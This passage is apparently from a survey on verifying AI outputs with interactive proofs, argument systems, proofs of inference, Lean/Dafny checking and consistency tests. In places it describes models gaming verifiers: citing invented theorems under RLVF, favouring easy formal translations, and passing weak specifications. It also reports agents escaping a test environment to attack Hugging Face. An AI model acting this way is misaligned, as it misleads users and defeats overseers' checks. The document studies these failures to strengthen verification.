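The auditor can also avoid collecting so many inputs if a program generates them. The program turns a string of random bits into an input, such as a made-up customer question, and always produces the same input from the same bits. The auditor sends the owner a short seed that determines 2,500 strings of bits. The owner generates and evaluates all 2,500 inputs, while the auditor generates only those it wants to check. The table compares the three approaches for g = 0.02, ignoring constants.

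| Approach | Inputs the auditor obtains | Auditor's evaluations | Owner's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 2,500 | 2,500 | None |
| With the owner, real inputs | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
| With the owner, generated inputs | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

Generated inputs also let many auditors share the owner's work. The parties fix the model, the generator and the scoring rules, then take the seed from a public random event, such as a lottery draw. The owner evaluates the model on the resulting inputs once, and each auditor makes its own secret spot checks. By the paper's formula, covering 100 scoring rules instead of one takes only about 2.2 times as many inputs, but any rule that relies on human judgment still needs its own grading. Auditors could share real inputs this way only if they trusted someone to collect and publish them.

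However, the proof applies only to the generated inputs. If the total variation distance between generated and real inputs is at most 1%, the model's score on real inputs is within one point of its score on generated ones. But for a group that makes up 5% of the generated data, the corresponding bound allows a difference of 50 points. The protocol does not measure the total variation distance, and measuring it may take a lot of data.

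### When owner and auditor grade differently

The spot-check protocol rejects after a single mismatch, so it assumes that both parties would always give an output the same grade. Human graders often disagree, especially about whether an output is harmful. Couteau and colleagues allow for this by setting a limit κ on the mean mismatch, which is the average difference between the owner's and the auditor's scores for the same input. With pass-or-fail grades, the mean mismatch is the share of outputs that the two parties grade differently.

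The auditor now accepts if at most a fraction g/2 of its checks produce a mismatch. Suppose g is 2% and κ is 0.5%, so the threshold is 1%. If the owner is honest, about 0.5% of the checks or fewer produce a mismatch, which is below the threshold. If the owner's reports differ by 2% from the average its own graders would give, they differ by at least 1.5% from the auditor's average, so at least 1.5% of the checks produce a mismatch on average, which is above the threshold.

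This works only if g is greater than 2κ. It takes about 1/(g − 2κ)² inputs and g/(g − 2κ)² checks, and both numbers grow quickly as g approaches 2κ. In the example, that is 10,000 inputs and 200 checks, four times as many of each as when the graders always agree.

For pass-or-fail grades, no protocol can work when g is below 2κ. Suppose the auditor's graders would pass 80% of outputs, and the owner's graders may disagree with them on up to 10% (κ = 10%). The score from the owner's graders could then be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the auditor can't tell which because it can use only its own graders. In this case g must be above 20 points, which is too coarse for most audits. The auditor also has to know κ in advance, since the protocol doesn't verify it.

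Small differences in numerical ratings are easier to handle. If the two parties' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 never differ by more than 0.1, the auditor can count only differences larger than that. For g = 0.21, this reduces the number of checks from about 2,100 to about 100, ignoring constants.

*Interactive Proofs with Noisy Data* (2026), concurrent work by Noga Amit, Guy Rothblum and Shafi Goldwasser, studies random errors instead. The prover and the verifier each see their own noisy version of the data, and rereading an item produces the same error. According to Couteau and colleagues, interactive proofs of this kind exist for every problem that parallel computers can solve very quickly, if the honest prover sees the data without errors and the noise rate is known. Otherwise, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some of these problems have no such proof.

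### Two rivals and a referee

An auditor may have to choose between two models. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, give the verifier two provers, at least one of whom is honest, though the verifier doesn't know which. In their example, a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction can require making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope.

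Suppose the researcher wants a model whose error rate is at most η = 2 percentage points above that of the better one. With a single prover, a method adapted from Goldwasser and colleagues' query delegation takes about 1/η² = 2,500 inputs, and the researcher needs the true results for about 1/η = 50 inputs to check the prover's answers. With two provers, the researcher needs at most one experiment:

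1. The researcher sends the same 2,500 inputs to both provers, and each reports all the true results.
2. If the provers agree on everything, all the reports are right, because one of the provers is honest.
3. If they disagree, the researcher picks one disputed input and does the experiment. The prover who was wrong is dishonest, so the researcher uses all of the other prover's reports.
4. The researcher chooses the model with fewer errors on the 2,500 inputs.

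The provers can run fewer experiments too. Where the two models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so only inputs where their predictions differ affect the choice. If the researcher accepts an error rate up to 10% higher than the better model's, in addition to the two points, each prover needs only about 100 experiments, ignoring constants.

A tolerance of two points is too coarse to compare a model that is wrong once in a million cases with one that is wrong twice. Canetti and colleagues therefore also give a protocol with only a relative tolerance, in which the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. The two models might disagree on only a tiny share of inputs, and the provers help the researcher sample from those inputs.

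The main tool verifies a sum over all inputs, such as the number of inputs on which the models differ. One prover states the total and the totals for two halves of the inputs. If the overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, and the other prover points it out. They then split that half the same way. With 100-bit inputs, there are about 10^30 possible inputs, but 100 rounds lead to a single one, which the verifier can check directly. With a single prover, nobody would point out the false half, so the verifier would have to choose at random and repeat the process many times.

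The provers may need to do exponential work to achieve this precision. Canetti and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general if the provers can only query the models. Even when everyone has the models' full descriptions, a fast protocol would give a fast algorithm for deciding whether logical formulas are satisfiable, and most theorists think no such algorithm exists.

The researcher must also be able to choose which experiment to do. Suppose one model is always right and another differs from it only on one kind of protein, which makes up 2% of the inputs. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the other model were always right. If the researcher only has a file of randomly chosen past results, they can't detect the lie until the file includes a protein of that kind. This takes on the order of 1/η results, about as many as with a single prover, so the second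 prover saves no labeled data in this case. The same bound applies to unlabeled inputs when the researcher can order experiments but doesn't know how common each input is.

Two companies that sell competing models have a reason to expose each other's errors. But if they collude, or both rely on the same faulty laboratory method, they may agree on a false result and the researcher will accept it.

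### What an audit takes for granted

These audits assume that the model is fixed before anyone draws the inputs. As in PAC verification, an owner who saw the inputs first could fit the model to them, and every spot check would still match. If the auditor reaches the model through the owner's servers, the owner could also answer with a better model than the one it sells. To rule this out, the auditor needs a separate proof that the stated model produced each output. Every update to the model requires a new audit.

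The parties must also agree on a test distribution, since the result applies only to that distribution. Even a representative sample of ordinary use may contain few of the unusual requests a malicious user would try.

Finally, the score has to measure what matters. An accuracy score is only as reliable as its answer key, and fairness has several reasonable definitions. If a bank approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point, but members of the first group are twice as likely to get a loan. Couteau and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the people who commission the audit.

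Neither Couteau and colleagues nor Canetti and colleagues report using their protocols in a real audit, and Couteau and colleagues say they are not proposing a complete auditing system. Canetti and colleagues mention one related protocol in commercial use, in which competing parties check each other's work, but it verifies ordinary computations, not a model's accuracy.

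## Does a proof have to withstand every prover, or only feasible ones?

Most of the protocols so far are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, a property called statistical soundness. Argument systems have only computational soundness, which means that convincing proofs of false claims may exist, but no prover with realistic computing power can find one. According to the survey *State of the Art Report* (2023), Brassard and colleagues introduced argument systems in 1986.

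Requiring a protocol to withstand only feasible provers can greatly reduce the number of questions and rounds it needs. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give both a proof system, which withstands every prover, and an argument system, which withstands only feasible ones. Both are for computations that rely on an expert's judgment, such as checking a long contract by asking a lawyer about each passage. They assume that the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the expert's answers change. Suppose ε is 1% and the questions come in d = 10 batches, each of which depends on the answers to earlier ones. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the verifier must ask the expert d/ε = 1,000 questions in the proof system but only 1/ε = 100 in the argument system. The number of rounds grows with d and the length of the computation in the proof system, but is constant in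 the argument system.

### Committing to a long proof

Many argument systems build on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem. By this theorem, a prover can rewrite any certificate as a longer proof that the verifier can check by reading a few random places. If the claim is false, any long proof the prover writes will have so many inconsistencies that a few random checks will probably find one.

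The proof is too long to send. But if the verifier only asks what certain positions in it contain, a dishonest prover can invent answers to fit the questions. So the prover has to commit to the whole proof before it sees the questions.

It can do this with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Since there are more inputs than outputs, some inputs must share a hash. Such a pair is a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if finding one is infeasible. Joe Kilian's protocol from 1992 uses such a function as follows:

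1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a suitable family and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes the long proof, hashes its pieces in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. It sends the root.
3. The verifier names a few random places in the proof.
4. The prover sends the contents of those places, together with the neighboring hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the root.

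This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. For a proof with a billion pieces, the root is 32 bytes, and opening one place takes about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. A prover that could open the same place in two ways would have found a collision. A prover with unlimited computing power could find one, so this protocol is an argument and not a proof.

### Removing the conversation

The verifier makes random choices only in step 3. The Fiat–Shamir transformation, which *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* uses for some of its certificates, replaces these choices with a hash of the claim and the root. The prover can then compute the questions alone and publish a single message that anyone can check. Silvio Micali applied this idea to Kilian's protocol.

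As with those certificates, a dishonest prover can retry in private. Here it changes a detail of its false proof to get a new root and new questions. With Q attempts, its chance of success can rise from s to about Qs. A soundness error of one in a million is small in a live conversation, but a computer that tries a million roots has a 63% chance of success. Designers therefore often aim for errors of around 2^(−100) or less.

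The transformation also requires the verifier to send only public random bits. It cannot replace the secret coin in the graph non-isomorphism protocol, because the prover itself would have to compute the coin.

### Arguments about distributions

Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, use hash trees to verify claims about an unknown distribution D, such as the distribution of plays over a catalog of N = 1,000,000 songs. They start from Chiesa and Gur's protocol, in which the prover sends a full description of D and the verifier compares it with about √N samples from D. Herman and Rothblum noticed that a suitable identity tester only looks up the probabilities of particular songs and draws samples from the described distribution. The prover can therefore commit to the full description and open only the parts that the tester needs.

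In their version of the hash tree, each node also records the total probability of the songs below it. Suppose a catalog has four songs with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The two nodes above them record 0.5 each, and the root records 1. To open the second song, the prover sends the probabilities of the first two songs (0.4 and 0.1), the two totals of 0.5 and the relevant hashes. The verifier checks the hashes and confirms that 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Without the totals, a dishonest prover could commit to probabilities that add up to more or less than 1, which could mislead the tester.

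The totals also let the verifier draw songs from the described distribution. It picks a random number between 0 and 1 and asks the prover to open the first song at which the running total reaches that number. The running totals are 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so if the verifier picks 0.45, the prover must open the second song.

If the tester accepts, the committed distribution is close to D, and the verifier can consult it without drawing more plays. For a label-invariant property, such as the number of songs in use, the verifier samples songs and their probabilities from the commitment and estimates the histogram. For other properties, the parties treat the description as a long string in which each song fills a number of positions proportional to its probability. The prover then uses an argument based on the PCP theorem to show that this string describes a distribution with the property. The verifier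 reads a few positions of the string by having the prover open the tree.

The table compares this argument system with Herman and Rothblum's 2024 unconditional proof system for properties that depend on the songs' names. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy.

| | Proof system | Argument system |
|---|---|---|
| Properties covered | Decidable by circuits of limited depth | Decidable in polynomial time |
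| Messages | Grows with the depth | 4 |
| Verifier's samples (N = 1,000,000) | N^(18/19) (480,000) | √N (1,000) |
| Communication | N^(37/38) (695,000), plus the depth | √N (1,000) |
| Sound against | Every prover | Provers with limited computing power |
| Assumption | None | Collision-resistant hashing |

The argument system is also less sensitive to the required accuracy. If the verifier must reject distributions that are 10 percentage points farther from the property than claimed, the bound is √N/0.1², or 100,000 plays. Learning the whole distribution to a similar accuracy takes about N/0.1², or 100 million plays.

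A client who wants to know whether an analyst found the best predictor for a dataset can now check the result of any polynomial-time algorithm, not just one of limited depth or memory. A prover with a certificate can even prove some properties that are hard to decide. For example, it could prove a claim about encrypted records if it holds the keys.

Limiting the prover's computing power cannot further reduce the number of samples the verifier needs, because the lower bound of about √N also holds for argument systems.

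The Fiat–Shamir transformation does not directly apply here because the verifier sends the prover its own samples from D, not just random bits. Each client therefore needs a live exchange with the prover. Herman and Rothblum leave open whether a public-coin version exists.

### Is a trained model a bounded prover?

An AI model runs on finite hardware, so Chen and colleagues treat it as computationally bounded. This bound still allows for a very powerful prover. Finding a collision in a good 256-bit hash function takes about 2^128 evaluations. A billion machines, each computing a trillion hashes per second, would need about 11 billion years.

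A trained model also benefits from all the computation that went into its training. Herman and Rothblum's theorem covers every polynomial-time prover, including those that start with stored information of polynomial length, such as a model's weights, however long that information took to compute. The weights do not help the prover find collisions, because the verifier picks the hash function after training. Many practical systems instead use one fixed, public hash function, so a single collision found during training could be stored in the weights and used in every later proof.

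The main reason for doubt is that training searches for whatever the verifier accepts, and RLVF rewards an accepted false proof as much as a valid one. If the soundness error is zero, there are no false proofs to find, but an argument system relies on false proofs being too hard to find. Blind search poses little risk, though a model that discovers a mathematical shortcut would be far more dangerous. RLVF learns nothing until its first success, and the month-long run on greatest common divisors made only about 8 billion (2^33) attempts.

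AI systems found several such shortcuts in 2026, though in other parts of cryptography:

- In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, and its attack reduced the work of breaking the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.
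- In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA, an outdated version of a widely used system. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.
- On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement does not name the algorithms, but it rules out any effect on the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

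HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. Neither result affects collision-resistant hashing, the assumption behind Herman and Rothblum's arguments. The December findings probably don't affect it either, since one of NIST's post-quantum standards builds signatures entirely from hash functions. Argument systems based on elliptic curves may be less safe, because they rely on algebraic problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

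Nobody has proved that collision-resistant hash functions exist, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. HAWK shows that an assumption can pass expert review and then fail within days.

An argument only has to resist the provers that exist when someone checks it. If someone breaks a hash function in 2040, claims verified in 2026 do not become false. But anyone who checks a published argument afterwards would also need evidence that it dates from before the break. Statistically sound proofs avoid this problem.

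### Proving which model answered

Argument systems can show that a company ran the model it promised. A customer who sends a question to a hosted language model normally cannot tell whether the company used a cheaper model, cut the answer short or manipulated the random choices. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents an argument system that addresses all three. The company commits to the model's weights once. With each answer, it proves that these weights, the customer's question and a random seed the company did not choose produced exactly that text.

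The prover commits to the weights and all the intermediate results with hash trees. It then has to show that up to about a trillion numbers satisfy the model's equations, which it does with the sumcheck protocol, a method for verifying very large sums. In Canetti and colleagues' protocol, a rival prover points out which half of a false total is wrong. Sumcheck needs no rival:

1. The prover sends a polynomial g of low degree, where g(0) and g(1) are supposed to be the totals of the two halves. The verifier checks that they add up to the claimed total.
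2. The verifier picks a random number r, and the prover has to justify the value g(r) in the same way, using a sum with half as many terms.
3. After n rounds, a sum of 2^n terms comes down to one value, which the verifier checks against the commitments.

If the claimed total is false, g must differ from the true polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at most at three points, and Sable draws r from about 2^124 numbers. For a sum of a trillion terms, which takes 40 rounds, the chance that a false total goes undetected is at most 120/2^124, or about 6 in 10^36.

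The commitments add a larger error, and Solberg puts the total at 2^(−103) for the interactive version. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a prover that evaluates the hash function 2^60 times could succeed with probability at most about 2^(−43), or one in 9 trillion.

For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes, and the verifier checks it in 19 seconds on one processor core, without the model's weights.

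The proof concerns a modified model, in which Sable replaces the usual floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic rounds, and its results can change with the hardware and with the other requests being processed at the same time. On a standard set of texts, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.7 points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a math test.

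Each Sable proof also reveals some of the model's weights, and a customer could reconstruct all of them from about 19,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are already public. Solberg describes a concurrent system from Anthropic, FlashProve, that hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters, but by default each of its proofs covers only one token of the answer.

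These systems prove that a computation took place, but not that its result is right. If a model says that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 51, Sable can prove that the model gave this answer. The GCD verifier would reject 51 and accept 53, but its acceptance doesn't show which model produced the answer.

An auditor can use proofs of inference to check that a model's owner does not answer test questions with a better model. The owner could commit to all the outputs and then prove only those the auditor picks for spot checks. At Sable's price, proofs for 150 outputs of up to 4,096 tokens would cost about $10.

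### Verifiers without a soundness theorem

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a sound verifier, so developers use a trained model or a set of tests instead. They can still measure how often it makes mistakes. For a particular prover P, the average-case soundness error is

s_P = Pr[V accepts, given that y is wrong],

where the input x comes from the distribution μ, and P produces the output y and the answers to V's questions. The ordinary soundness error s is an upper limit on s_P for every prover.

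For a fixed prover, average-case soundness is enough to bound correctness. The derivation of α ≥ β − s uses only the probability that V accepts this prover's wrong answers, so α ≥ β − s_P also holds. But when training changes the prover, the measured value of s_P no longer applies.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and always gets the other 30% wrong. A trained verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong answer except the one in a thousand that cite an invented theorem. The measured s_P is 0.1%, and the model's Verifiability is 70.03%.

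RLVF then trains the model on accepted transcripts. On the questions it cannot answer, the only accepted transcripts cite invented theorems, so the model can learn to cite one every time. Its Verifiability rises to 100%, while its correctness stays at 70%. With the old value of s_P, the bound would imply that at least 99.9% of its answers are right, but the true s_P is now 100%.

Training the verifier as well does not necessarily solve the problem. Paradise treats this as a game between a prover and a verifier, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing. For claims with certificates, every equilibrium gives completeness and soundness if the verifier chooses its strategy first, because it must then allow for every possible response. This guarantee fails if the prover chooses first or both choose at once, because a verifier that only responds to one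 known prover gains nothing by guarding against others.

### The cost of never accepting an error

*Verify to Amplify* analyzes verifiers that learn from examples chosen in any way, including by a prover that adapts to earlier verdicts. The learner has a class H of possible verifiers, one of which is always right. It judges one piece of reasoning at a time, and after each verdict an expert reveals the correct one.

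If the learner may make both kinds of mistake, it can follow the majority of the verifiers that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most about log₂|H| mistakes, or 19 with a million possible verifiers.

A learner that must never accept an error has to reject a step whenever any remaining verifier would reject it. Suppose there are 1,000 proof techniques, exactly one of which is invalid, and each verifier in H rejects a different one. The learner has to reject each technique the first time it appears, because it might be the invalid one. It may therefore reject 999 valid proofs before it knows which technique is invalid. In general, such a learner can make as many as |H| − 1 mistakes.

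Allowing even one false acceptance can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. In the example, the learner could accept every technique until the expert reports an error, and would make only one mistake in total. The table shows the paper's general upper bound for a class of a million verifiers.

| False acceptances allowed | Total mistakes, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
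| 18 | 19 |

Unlike a measurement of s_P, these limits still hold when the prover trains against the verifier. But they require an expert who corrects every mistake the learner makes and a class H that contains a perfect verifier. They also cap the total number of false acceptances over the learner's lifetime, not the chance of one on any particular question, so a user whose question comes up early could still receive a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

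## How far do these methods reach beyond toy tasks?

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer that proves its answers, but Euclid's algorithm finds the same answers in a few steps. Much larger models now write proofs in research mathematics, and a sound verifier can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Outside mathematics and software, few tasks have such a verifier.

### Proofs in Lean

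Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a catalog of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that had received about 4,000 problems. Kang and Kim (2026) report in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that the catalog held 719 manuscripts as of October 9, many with Lean versions.

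Systems that write Lean proofs are self-proving models, as Amit and colleagues point out for earlier provers in Lean and similar languages. The input is a formal statement, the output is the answer "provable", and the proof is a script. Lean's kernel is the verifier. It sends the prover no queries and uses no randomness, and its soundness error is zero as long as it has no bugs and the axioms are consistent.

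Chen and Li distinguish systems that write a whole proof at once from those that propose one step at a time and get feedback from Lean after each. In both cases, the finished script is an ordinary certificate. The exchange with Lean helps the model search for a proof, but a user can check the script without repeating that exchange.

Kang and Kim analyze a loop in which a model proposes proofs of a statement and a checker tests them until one passes or a budget runs out. The ground truth is whether the statement has a proof, and only the answer "provable" comes with a certificate, so the loop is always right when it gives that answer. But no algorithm can decide which statements are provable, so the loop must give up on infinitely many statements that do have proofs. A better model finds more proofs within the same budget, but it cannot remove this limit.

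OpenAI's catalog does not measure Verifiability. It has about 18 manuscripts for every 100 problems, but only some of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns in its notes that some of the others could have flaws.

### What the checker does not settle

Lean checks that a script proves a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended, which they can do without reading the proof. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers. It states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, requires more care. A reader has to confirm the definition of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, and the definitions it depends on. Readers can test such a definition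 by proving known facts from it, such as ζ(2) = π²/6.

Some mistakes in a formal statement become apparent because nobody can prove it. For example, if the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem allowed zero, it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no n would qualify, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

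A true statement can also be weaker than its reader thinks. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. OpenAI's catalog includes a Lean version of the same claim with 7/8 in place of 1/2. The catalog labels it correctly, but someone who overlooked the fraction could take it for the full result. The list of Lean versions gives its own review status as unchecked.

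Lean's conventions can mislead too. Its natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A program that computes a bank balance with these numbers would provably never show a negative one, even when the account is overdrawn.

This problem is worse when a model also translates the user's question into Lean. RLVF rewards any accepted proof, so it can favor translations that are easy to prove over faithful ones. A script can also add the desired theorem as a new axiom, so the verifier must check which axioms each proof uses.

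### Verified code

The same approach works for software. In Dafny, a developer specifies what a program must do. A model can then write the program, along with annotations that help Dafny prove the program meets the specification. For a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, a useful annotation is that the total after i steps is i(i + 1)/2. Dafny checks that this holds at the start, that each step preserves it, and that it gives the right total at the end.

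A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, and RLVF would reward that program as much as one that sorts correctly. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as provers on MERLIN-BENCH, a benchmark with eight tasks each in Lean, Dafny and DRAT, a format for proofs that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol solved an average of 16 of the 24 tasks over three runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra solved about 12. OpenAI had already released stronger models when the paper appeared in November 2026. The benchmark also gives little information about how models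 would do on large programs, because it has only eight Dafny tasks.

Security is one area where a proof can be worth more than tests. Kang and Kim contrast Σ₁ statements, which are true if some candidate passes a check that a program can carry out, with Π₁ statements, which are true if every candidate passes. One working exploit establishes the Σ₁ statement "this program has an exploit", but no finite list of failed attacks establishes the Π₁ statement "this program has no exploit".

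In July 2026, AI agents based on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. A proof that the environment had no exploit would have ruled out every attack within its specification, but not attacks that the specification left out, such as one that relied on faulty hardware.

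### Do verifiable rewards implement RLVF?

In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of language models trained with "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its answer. Amit and colleagues, who had published RLVF six months earlier, write that RLVR implements their method. In the March 2026 lecture, Paradise described how RLVR spread to medical questions, robotics and other fields during 2025.

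The part of the gradient that comes from the reward is the same as in RLVF. RLVR also adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. It maximizes

(probability of acceptance) − λ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions. For a single question, the best possible trade-off multiplies the starting model's odds of acceptance by e^(1/λ). With λ = 0.05, this factor is about 485 million. Even if the starting model solved a question only once in a million tries, the best trade-off would have a success rate of 99.8%. A small penalty therefore does not prevent high Verifiability, although training may still fail to reach it.

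The important difference is in the checks. Paradise reports gains for Tülu 3 on benchmarks including GSM8K and MATH, two sets of math problems with known answers. To reward a model on such problems, the training program compares the model's final answer with a stored key. This check is perfectly sound, but it works only for questions in the key. Bob needs the model because he doesn't have the answer to his algebra question, so he can't check the model's answer this way.

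A check against a stored answer key accepts exactly the right answers, so Verifiability is the same as correctness. A high score therefore shows only that the model is accurate on average. A verifier as Amit and colleagues define it has to work on every input without knowing the answer, so it needs a proof.

Other rewards fit the definition better. A third benchmark, IFEval, uses instructions such as "write more than 400 words", and a program can check whether a response follows them for any new request. The table compares common types of reward.

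| Source of the reward | Can a user run the check on a new question? | What acceptance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | No | The answer matches the key |
| Word count or format | Yes | The text follows that instruction |
| Unit tests | Yes, if someone writes the tests | The program works on the tested inputs |
| Trained judge | Yes | The judge approves, with no proven limit on its errors |
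| Lean or Dafny | Yes, once there is a formal statement | The formal statement holds |

Paradise acknowledged in the lecture that the verifiers used so far had rarely been provably sound. The success of RLVR is good evidence that models can learn from a single bit of feedback at large scale. It does not show that users can check the answers, except where the reward comes from a check like those in Lean and Dafny.

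### What different tasks lack

These methods need an efficient honest prover, a sound verifier and a clear ground truth. The GCD task has all three, but most other tasks lack at least one.

Theorem proving has no known efficient honest prover, meaning a fast procedure that finds a proof whenever a short one exists. A developer therefore cannot generate unlimited transcripts for TL, but can start with human-written proofs and continue with RLVF or self-play.

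Programs that solve logical formulas can show that a formula has no satisfying assignment by deriving a contradiction from its conditions, but the derivation can be too long to check. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) presents a protocol in which a verifier questions several provers about such a derivation, along with a proof-of-concept implementation. Its analysis assumes that a prover answers certain queries as if from a fixed table, without adapting to earlier questions.

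Some tasks, such as reviewing a contract or reading an X-ray, may have a right answer but no sound algorithm for checking it. Chen and colleagues handle some of these tasks by letting the verifier consult an expert, but the guarantee then assumes that nearly all the expert's answers are right. A person can also act as the verifier. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their question-and-answer protocol is an interactive proof, but the theorem treats the verifier as an algorithm, and they note that a human would need a separate formal treatment. For example, a tired reviewer might skip a check, which the theorem doesn't cover.

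Forecasts of single events have no ground truth when the user needs them. If a model gives a 30% chance that a bridge will fail within ten years, nobody can check that figure today, and even the eventual outcome will not show whether it was right. A verifier can still check whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

### Checking consistency when truth is out of reach

Suppose a model estimates that a train is late on 60% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, and that it rained on 80% of the days when the train was late and 20% of the days when it was on time. Each estimate is plausible, but they cannot all be right. The first two imply that rain multiplies the odds of a late train by 6 (from 20:80 to 60:40), while the last two imply that a late train multiplies the odds of rain by 16 (from 20:80 to 80:20). These two factors must be equal in any joint distribution, that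 is, any assignment of probabilities to the combinations of weather and punctuality.

Replacing the 80% with 60% makes the four estimates consistent. They then imply that rain and late trains both occur on a third of all days. If it actually rains once a year, the estimates are still consistent but wrong.

Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, studies how hard this check is when x and y are long strings of bits. Circuits, which can represent neural networks, compute the conditional probabilities p(x|y) and p(y|x). If none of these probabilities is zero, they fit a joint distribution exactly when

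p(x₁|y₁) p(y₁|x₂) p(x₂|y₂) p(y₂|x₁) = p(y₁|x₁) p(x₁|y₂) p(y₂|x₂) p(x₂|y₁)

for all x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. For the original estimates about the train, the left side is 0.0512 and the right side is 0.0192.

A single violated equation is a short proof of inconsistency that anyone can check by evaluating both sides. Showing consistency is much harder because there may be only one violation among a huge number of equations. If x and y have 20 bits each, about a trillion of the equations are independent. Emerson proves that checking consistency is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. The proof turns the formula into two sets of conditional probabilities that are consistent unless some setting makes the formula false.

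Probabilities of zero make the problem even harder. Emerson discusses a known example in which x and y each take three values. All the equations above hold, but no joint distribution fits. The contradiction appears only in a loop of six steps, each of which changes either x or y. Multiplying the probability ratios along the loop should give 1, but it gives 1/8. In larger examples, the shortest such loop can be exponentially long. Emerson proves that deciding consistency is PSPACE-complete when probabilities can be zero, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

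Since IP = PSPACE, an interactive proof of consistency exists in both cases. A prover could convince a polynomial-time verifier that all the conditional probabilities fit one joint distribution, even though the verifier could never check every equation itself. But the verifier would need a full description of the circuits, and the theorem does not provide an efficient honest prover.

Situational Intelligence's *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) concerns the more general problem of whether a verifier can confirm in polynomial time that a predictor's answers to many conditional-probability queries are consistent. It is motivated by a proposal to make AI safe by making its predictions honest. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such a system, which would predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Paradise's lecture also listed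 work on a proof system with several provers for an "AI Scientist", done with Yoshua Bengio, who leads the LawZero research, and others.

Consistency is only a partial test of honesty. A predictor could compute all its answers from one falsified joint distribution, and they would still be consistent. The test would catch a predictor that falsified its prediction for one event but left related predictions unchanged.

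Tests on a few questions at a time are easier to run but show less. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives exact conditions under which a model's probabilities for a pair of propositions are consistent. Even if every pair passes, there may be no joint distribution that fits all the propositions. For example, a model might assign each of three events a probability of 50% and assign zero probability to any two of them having the same outcome. Each pair is consistent on its own, but every event either happens or doesn't, so at least two of the three must have the same outcome.

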